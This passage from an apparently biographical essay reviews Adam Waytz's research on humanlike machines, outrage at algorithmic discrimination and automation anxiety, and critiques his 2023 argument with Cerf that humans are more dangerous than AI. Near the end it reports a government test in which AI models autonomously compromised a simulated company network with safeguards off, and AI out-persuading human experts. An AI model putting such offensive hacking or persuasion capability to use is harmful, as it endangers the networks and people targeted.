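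An AI can also seem humanlike by governing itself (autonomy) or by sensing and feeling (sentience). Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. In four preregistered experiments, 2,702 people read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on and stop its calculations to read about the wind, while the sentient Corion took intense pleasure in a cool breeze. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, sentience did far more than autonomy to make Corion seem to have a mind (partial eta squared, a measure of explained variation, was 0.49 against 0.11). Only autonomy made AI seem more harmful, and the effect was tiny (0.003).

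The experiments did not measure trust, so they cannot settle the dispute. They suggest that a machine that seems to feel raises different concerns from one that acts on its own, and Iris had some of both qualities. They also complicate the 2012 theory that experience brings moral rights and agency brings responsibility. Autonomy raised people's moral concern for AI almost as much as sentience did, possibly because the autonomous Corion also seemed somewhat more sentient.

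On balance, the critics are right that people can trust a machine more because it seems human, even when it is no more capable. The extent of the harm is much less clear. None of these experiments tested the most important question, which is whether a humanlike machine makes people more likely to follow bad advice they could have rejected.

### Less outrage at algorithms

In the crash, a human name and voice reduced blame for a machine and its makers. In hiring, simply being a machine seems to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, a 2022 paper by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, including Waytz, reports eight studies on gender discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. Gaskell, in *We’re More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*,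 puts the total at more than 3,900 participants in Canada, Norway and the United States.

Bigman and colleagues had predicted this because machines seem to lack prejudiced motives. Consistent with that explanation, people were more outraged when the algorithm's programmers were men at a company with a reputation for sexism. That result also fits Pizarro and colleagues' account, since it suggests that people look past the algorithm for someone whose character they can judge. In a sample of more than 150 tech workers in Norway, the lower outrage at algorithmic discrimination persisted even among those who reported knowing more about AI.

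An employer could therefore escape some of the anger over discrimination by letting software make the decision. Bigman and colleagues found that people were also less likely to hold the company legally liable. But companies get less credit when an algorithm reduces inequality than when employees do. Where the researchers varied who made the decision and kept the discrimination the same, the results support the claim that the choice of decision-maker changed how people reacted to a described case. They are weaker evidence of how a rejected applicant would react.

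The explanation is less certain than the effect. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported four studies with 1,252 people, who saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. This was a conference poster, but Bigman worked on both projects, so the result is hard to dismiss as a rival group's misunderstanding.

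### Religion, creativity and immigration

*The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter Waytz co-wrote with Gray, Yam and others, describes machines, from pulleys to tractors, as "agents of replacement". Waytz has also studied how this replacement affects people's wider beliefs, where causes are much harder to establish.

The boldest claim is the title of a 2023 article that Waytz wrote with Jackson, Yam, Tang and Sibley, *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*. Under the three-factor theory, one possible mechanism is that people whose machines give them more control have less need to explain events by a god's intentions. But researchers can't randomly assign countries to automate, and places with many robots also tend to be richer and better educated, either of which could weaken religion on its own. A link between automation and religious decline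 would therefore be suggestive, but not strong enough to justify the word "explains".

In 2024, Waytz listed a working paper by Gamez-Djokic, Waytz and Kouchaki whose title puts creativity first in ordinary people's beliefs about how automation will change work. Any link between valuing creativity and automation threat, the belief that machines endanger human jobs or career prospects, would be hard to interpret. Feeling threatened might lead people to value creativity more, or people who prize creative work might be more alarmed by machines to begin with. Unlike a survey, an experiment that made some participants feel threatened could distinguish between these explanations.

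In *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (2020), Gamez-Djokic and Waytz reported 12 studies with 31,581 participants. Seven used existing data from the United States and Europe, collected between 1986 and 2017, and found that people who worried more about automation had more negative attitudes toward immigrants. Later studies linked the same worry to support for restrictive immigration policies. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz think that automation makes immigrants seem more threatening to people's jobs and resources, and to their group's values. The survey data cannot rule out that some people are anxious about every kind of change.

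An experiment on layoffs addresses this objection more directly. According to APS's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears*, participants decided whom to lay off because of either automation or restructuring, and those in the automation group laid off a larger percentage of immigrants. This is the best causal evidence in the paper, though the decisions were hypothetical.

Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports three studies in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang told people how many jobs automation might take. Their views on immigration did not change, which does not fit the idea that thinking about automation makes people more hostile to immigrants. Perhaps information about the economy is too remote, and people turn on immigrants only when they have to decide who keeps a job. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced* (2020), which Bigman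 and colleagues cite, Jackson, Castelo and Gray suggest that AI may instead bring people together by drawing attention to their shared humanity. Both effects could be real. A robot may make a foreign colleague seem more like oneself, but only until the two people have to compete for one job.

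## His public case that humans are the greater danger

In July 2011, Waytz asked in the online magazine Slate whether Americans would be able to adapt to self-driving cars. It is the earliest popular article on technology listed on his CV. For several years, much of his popular writing was about whether people would accept machines. In 2014, he and Norton wrote about making robots less creepy. Waytz also lists a piece from that year for The Atlantic, "Why Robots Could Be Awesome Whistleblowers", in *General Audience Articles*. The idea fits his research on whistleblowing. If loyalty keeps people quiet about a colleague's fraud, a robot without that loyalty has an advantage in reporting it.

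In a 2014 Slate essay, Waytz connected the way people humanize machines to the way they dehumanize each other. American soldiers in Iraq had held funerals for bomb-disposal robots. At a meeting on dehumanization, Waytz had heard a Marine veteran describe, with regret, how troops coped with combat by dehumanizing the enemy, calling dead Iraqis "Crispies". Waytz concluded that people see humanness as a matter of degree. In his driving simulator, a name, a gender and a voice were enough to make people treat a car as humanlike. He argued that people who overlook such features in a beggar or a coworker are more likely to treat that person as a mindless object.

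Critics since Karl Marx have worried that humanlike machines will replace human contact and so dehumanize people. Waytz replied that it was "equally likely" that technology would reveal new ways of seeing humanity. He gave no evidence for that estimate, and his experiments with Epley are a reason to doubt it. In them, people who felt socially connected saw less of a mind in strangers. A machine that made its owner feel connected might have the same effect.

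### *The Power of Human*

By 2019 Waytz sounded more like the critics. In *The Power of Human*, Waytz (2019) argued that technology gives people unprecedented access to one another and so frees them from having to deal with one another. Someone can follow a friend's moods on social media for years without ever phoning them. As a result, he thinks, people increasingly overlook each other's humanity. According to Kirkus Reviews (2019), his examples include drone pilots who call the children they have bombed "fun-sized terrorists". He also cites polls in which far fewer people say that others can be trusted now than in 1970.

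In *In an Automated World, Human Connections Can Still Thrive*, Keywell and Waytz give the milder example of commuters on Chicago's Purple Line, who buy a card from a vending machine, touch it to a sensor and travel to Evanston with almost no human contact. The two warn that businesses, too, lose something when workers and customers never meet.

Waytz argues in the book that nothing affects people psychologically as much as other people do. Their presence can make an experience feel significant and encourage people to behave morally. He also cites research in which people with strong social relationships survived at twice the rate of those with weak ones. That is only a correlation, and it could arise partly because illness can cut people off from their friends.

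Kirkus Reviews thought the book raised good questions but did not always answer them, and that Waytz did not tie the fall in trust closely enough to income inequality. Technology cannot fully explain the fall, because much of it came before social media.

*Does online technology make us more or less sociable?*, a 2018 review by Waytz and Gray, is more cautious than the book. They judged much of the evidence inconclusive and proposed that the effect depends on what online contact adds to or replaces. It helps when it supplements a close relationship, such as when old friends message each other between visits, or when deep contact in person is hard to get, such as for someone who is housebound. It does harm when superficial contact online replaces deeper contact offline. By this standard, the Purple Line's vending machine does little harm, since few commuters were close to the ticket clerk.

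### Dividing work between people and machines

Many of the book's remedies concern work. In *How You Should Divvy Up Work Between People and Machines*, a 2019 episode of Kellogg's podcast The Insightful Leader, Waytz advises managers to leave moral questions to people and give machines rote work and some emotional labor.

His example for moral questions is Amazon's same-day delivery service. An algorithm chose the eligible ZIP codes using data such as the locations of shipping centers and existing customers. It had no data on race, yet it disproportionately excluded predominantly African-American neighborhoods. Managers then added many of them back. Waytz concludes that a person should always check whether such a system discriminates against anyone. But Bloomberg reporters found the problem, so the case supports outside scrutiny at least as much as trust in managers.

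As an example of automating rote work, Waytz describes a cybersecurity platform from MIT that searches millions of pieces of data for threats. On its own it raises many false alarms, so human experts review some of its output and the system learns from their corrections. The machine does the tedious searching and leaves people the unusual cases that hold their interest. Waytz also praises the shoe retailer Zappos for letting its call-center staff talk to customers without a script.

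The advice on emotional labor is more surprising, because Waytz and Norton had found that people were especially uncomfortable with robots doing jobs that require feeling. Waytz has simple tasks in mind, such as a hospital robot giving directions so that nurses can save their energy for patients in distress. Software that recognizes a caller's voice can also spare bank staff the irritation that security questions provoke. Waytz reports in *Humans and Machines* that one European bank's system shortened calls by 15 seconds and that 93 percent of clients rated it 9 out of 10. The client ratings don't show whether the system reduced employee burnout, which was a main reason for the advice.

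Waytz also wants people to work less and to stop defining themselves by their jobs. In IndustryWeek's *Creating a Human-Friendly Workplace in an Age of Automation* (2019), he calls for "committing seriously to leisure", meaning more vacation and fewer expectations about evening email. He doesn't count office foosball tables as leisure, because employees who use them are still at work.

Waytz's advice on dividing work between people and machines depends on what machines could do in 2019, when he said that robots had not caught up with people in social intelligence or empathy. IndustryWeek contrasted Zappos's unscripted staff with chatbots, which could follow a script. Chatbots can now improvise, so a manager applying his advice today would have to divide the work differently.

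### The 2023 article with Moran Cerf

In 2022 Waytz began teaching Kellogg's course on leading AI, and by the following summer he had consulted with Google on its chatbot, Bard. In July 2023 he was a guest on Singularity Radio's *FBL110*. According to Singularity's episode description, one theme of the conversation was that people who demonize technology often miss the real source of society's troubles, the people using it.

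A month later, Cerf and Waytz made that case in *If you worry about humanity, you should be more scared of humans*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They argued that people already cause the harms that the public fears from AI. Moran Cerf is a neuroscientist and business professor at Columbia who used to work in cybersecurity and now studies nuclear decisions. The contributor note mentions Waytz's work for Google, though the disclosure statement reports no potential conflict of interest.

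In the article, Cerf and Waytz call fears about misinformation, unemployment and machines outpacing human intelligence "well founded", and they write that AI can become an imminent danger. But in 2023 they thought human decision-making was a far bigger threat than AI, and that AI was the best tool for improving it. They complain that people ask whether AI does a task perfectly, when people should ask whether it does the task better than a person.

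On misinformation, they cite a 2018 study by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral of 126,000 stories shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. False news spread faster than true news, and the researchers attributed the difference to humans rather than bots. This is good evidence about who spread false stories in those years, but weak evidence about chatbots that can write them. Kellogg Insight reports that Waytz, in research with Shane Schweitzer and Kyle Dobson, found that people are more inclined to attribute a message to a bot when it contradicts their politics, so they sometimes blame machines for what other people say.

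On nuclear war, Cerf and Waytz cite war games in which senior leaders showed an "alarming tendency" to err toward launching catastrophic attacks. They say that in their own work, AI made better decisions in nearly all scenarios, usually by choosing at once what people chose only after more thought. They give no numbers, and their source for the war games is a *Financial Times* article. If leaders reach the right answer once they deliberate, giving them more time would help too. AI advice would be most valuable when they can't have more time, as when a president has minutes to respond to a missile alert.

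The evidence on bias is stronger. Amazon once tried a hiring algorithm that rated women lower than men, largely because it had learned from ten years of mostly male résumés. Cerf and Waytz see this as a machine copying a human fault, and they quote the economist Sendhil Mullainathan: "Biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people." Mullainathan and colleagues had studied an algorithm that UnitedHealth used to score patients' health risks. It measured illness by the cost of care, and because society spends less on Black patients, it underestimated how sick they were. Once the researchers found the cause, they could easily change the algorithm to give relatively unbiased scores. Another study made the kind of comparison Cerf and Waytz ask for, between people and machines facing the same decision, and found that algorithms could make less racially biased bail decisions than judges.

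A biased algorithm is easy to fix only after someone notices the bias and decides to act. Waytz's research with Bigman suggests that the pressure to act may be weak, since people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. One biased algorithm can also affect far more people than one prejudiced manager.

The article also departs from Waytz's 2019 advice that managers leave moral questions to people. He and Cerf called the idea that humans should stay in charge of hiring and lending "at best, questionable," because managers had rejected biased algorithms in favor of even more biased humans. The two positions are compatible if people audit the algorithm and let it make the individual decisions, but Waytz doesn't explain this in either the podcast or the article.

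Cerf and Waytz cite an IBM finding that human error caused 95 percent of security breaches. They also mention Jack Teixeira, a national guardsman who posted classified documents in an online chat group. He needed no sophisticated technology, because the Pentagon had given him top secret clearance. They write that the only worrying AI attacks at the time were those in which AI imitated people to trick others into revealing information. But the IBM figure cannot show whether people or machines are the more dangerous attackers, because falling for a phishing email is a human error whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

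Their figures on driving have a similar flaw. They attribute 98 percent of more than six million annual accidents to human error, but people drive nearly all the cars, so people would cause nearly all the accidents even if they were safer drivers than machines. Crashes per mile would be a fairer comparison. They also credit AI with correcting wrongful convictions that resulted from false identification, but they cite a *Vice* article about a Detroit police chief's estimate that facial recognition software misidentifies people 96 percent of the time.

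Cerf and Waytz also argue that people are responsible for much of what technology does. A company that replaces its customer service staff with bots has chosen to do so, and blaming technology "lets people off the hook". This is a good point about responsibility, but it doesn't settle how dangerous the technology is. A company whose competitors have all automated may feel it has little choice.

### The warnings they answered

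Cerf and Waytz were responding to two public statements from earlier in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Cerf and Waytz describe the second statement as suggesting drastic measures, but it proposes no particular measure.

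The open letter raised propaganda and jobs, which Cerf and Waytz discuss. It also asked whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They say almost nothing about that question, although their evidence is least relevant to it. The record of harm by people and by the AI of 2023 cannot show what systems more capable than people would do. In 1944 nuclear weapons had not yet killed anyone, while conventional bombs had killed a great many people, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that nuclear weapons were the smaller danger.

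Cerf and Waytz could reply that people decide whether to build such systems, so human judgment is still the root of the problem. The letter's supporters could accept this. They were asking people at AI labs to change their decisions, which makes sense only if human decisions are a large part of the danger.

### Whether alarm about AI is a distraction

Cerf and Waytz call warnings about AI a "red herring". They cite research on the "finite pool of attention", the idea that people who pay more attention to one threat pay less to others. If so, news about AI could crowd out news about the people who already spread lies or might start a war.

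The closest test is Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three preregistered experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Overall, participants worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

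This is strong evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction makes people forget what AI is doing now. Waytz makes a slightly different complaint, that fear of AI distracts from harm by humans, which Hoes and Gilardi did not measure. They also measured concern rather than attention, and a newspaper reader could worry about nuclear war as much as ever while seeing fewer articles about it. To test Waytz's claim, researchers would have to track whether coverage of human threats, or funding to reduce them, falls when alarm about AI rises.

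The Center for AI Safety's statement is an odd example of distraction because it gave the same priority to the risk from AI and to nuclear war, a threat that Cerf and Waytz want people to take more seriously.

### AI compared with people in 2026

Later evidence favors Waytz most in medicine. Cerf and Waytz wrote in 2023 that machines were increasingly outperforming doctors at diagnosis in some areas. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's "Building Medical Superintelligence" described a study the company had published in *Science*. Its system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the AI was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent. Someone who rejected the system because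 it misses 17 percent of the hard cases would be making the mistake Cerf and Waytz describe.

Their account of misinformation and hacking, however, is out of date. In "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. People may still share most false stories, but these results suggest that AI could be more useful than a skilled human persuader to someone trying to convince others that a false story is true.

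In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date" that the two OpenAI models had each compromised Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help in every completed run. Their safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra starting access. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. AI attacks are therefore no longer limited to tricking people into giving away passwords. Waytz would point out that a person may still choose the target, but that person now needs far less skill and money than a human hacking team would.

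These results also expose a weakness in the test Cerf and Waytz propose. Whether AI does better than a person is the right question for a task that everyone wants done well, such as diagnosing a tumor. But when the task is harmful, outperforming people makes AI more dangerous. Comparing AI with people seemed reassuring in 2023 but is now alarming for persuasion and hacking.

The 2023 article appears to be Waytz's latest public statement on AI risk. His newer entries at Kellogg Insight are mostly about climate policy, though one is about how people emphasize creativity in their résumés and careers when they see automation as a threat. In their 2025 handbook chapter, Gray and colleagues treat the threat of replacement by machines, including in art, sex and religion, as a subject for psychology.
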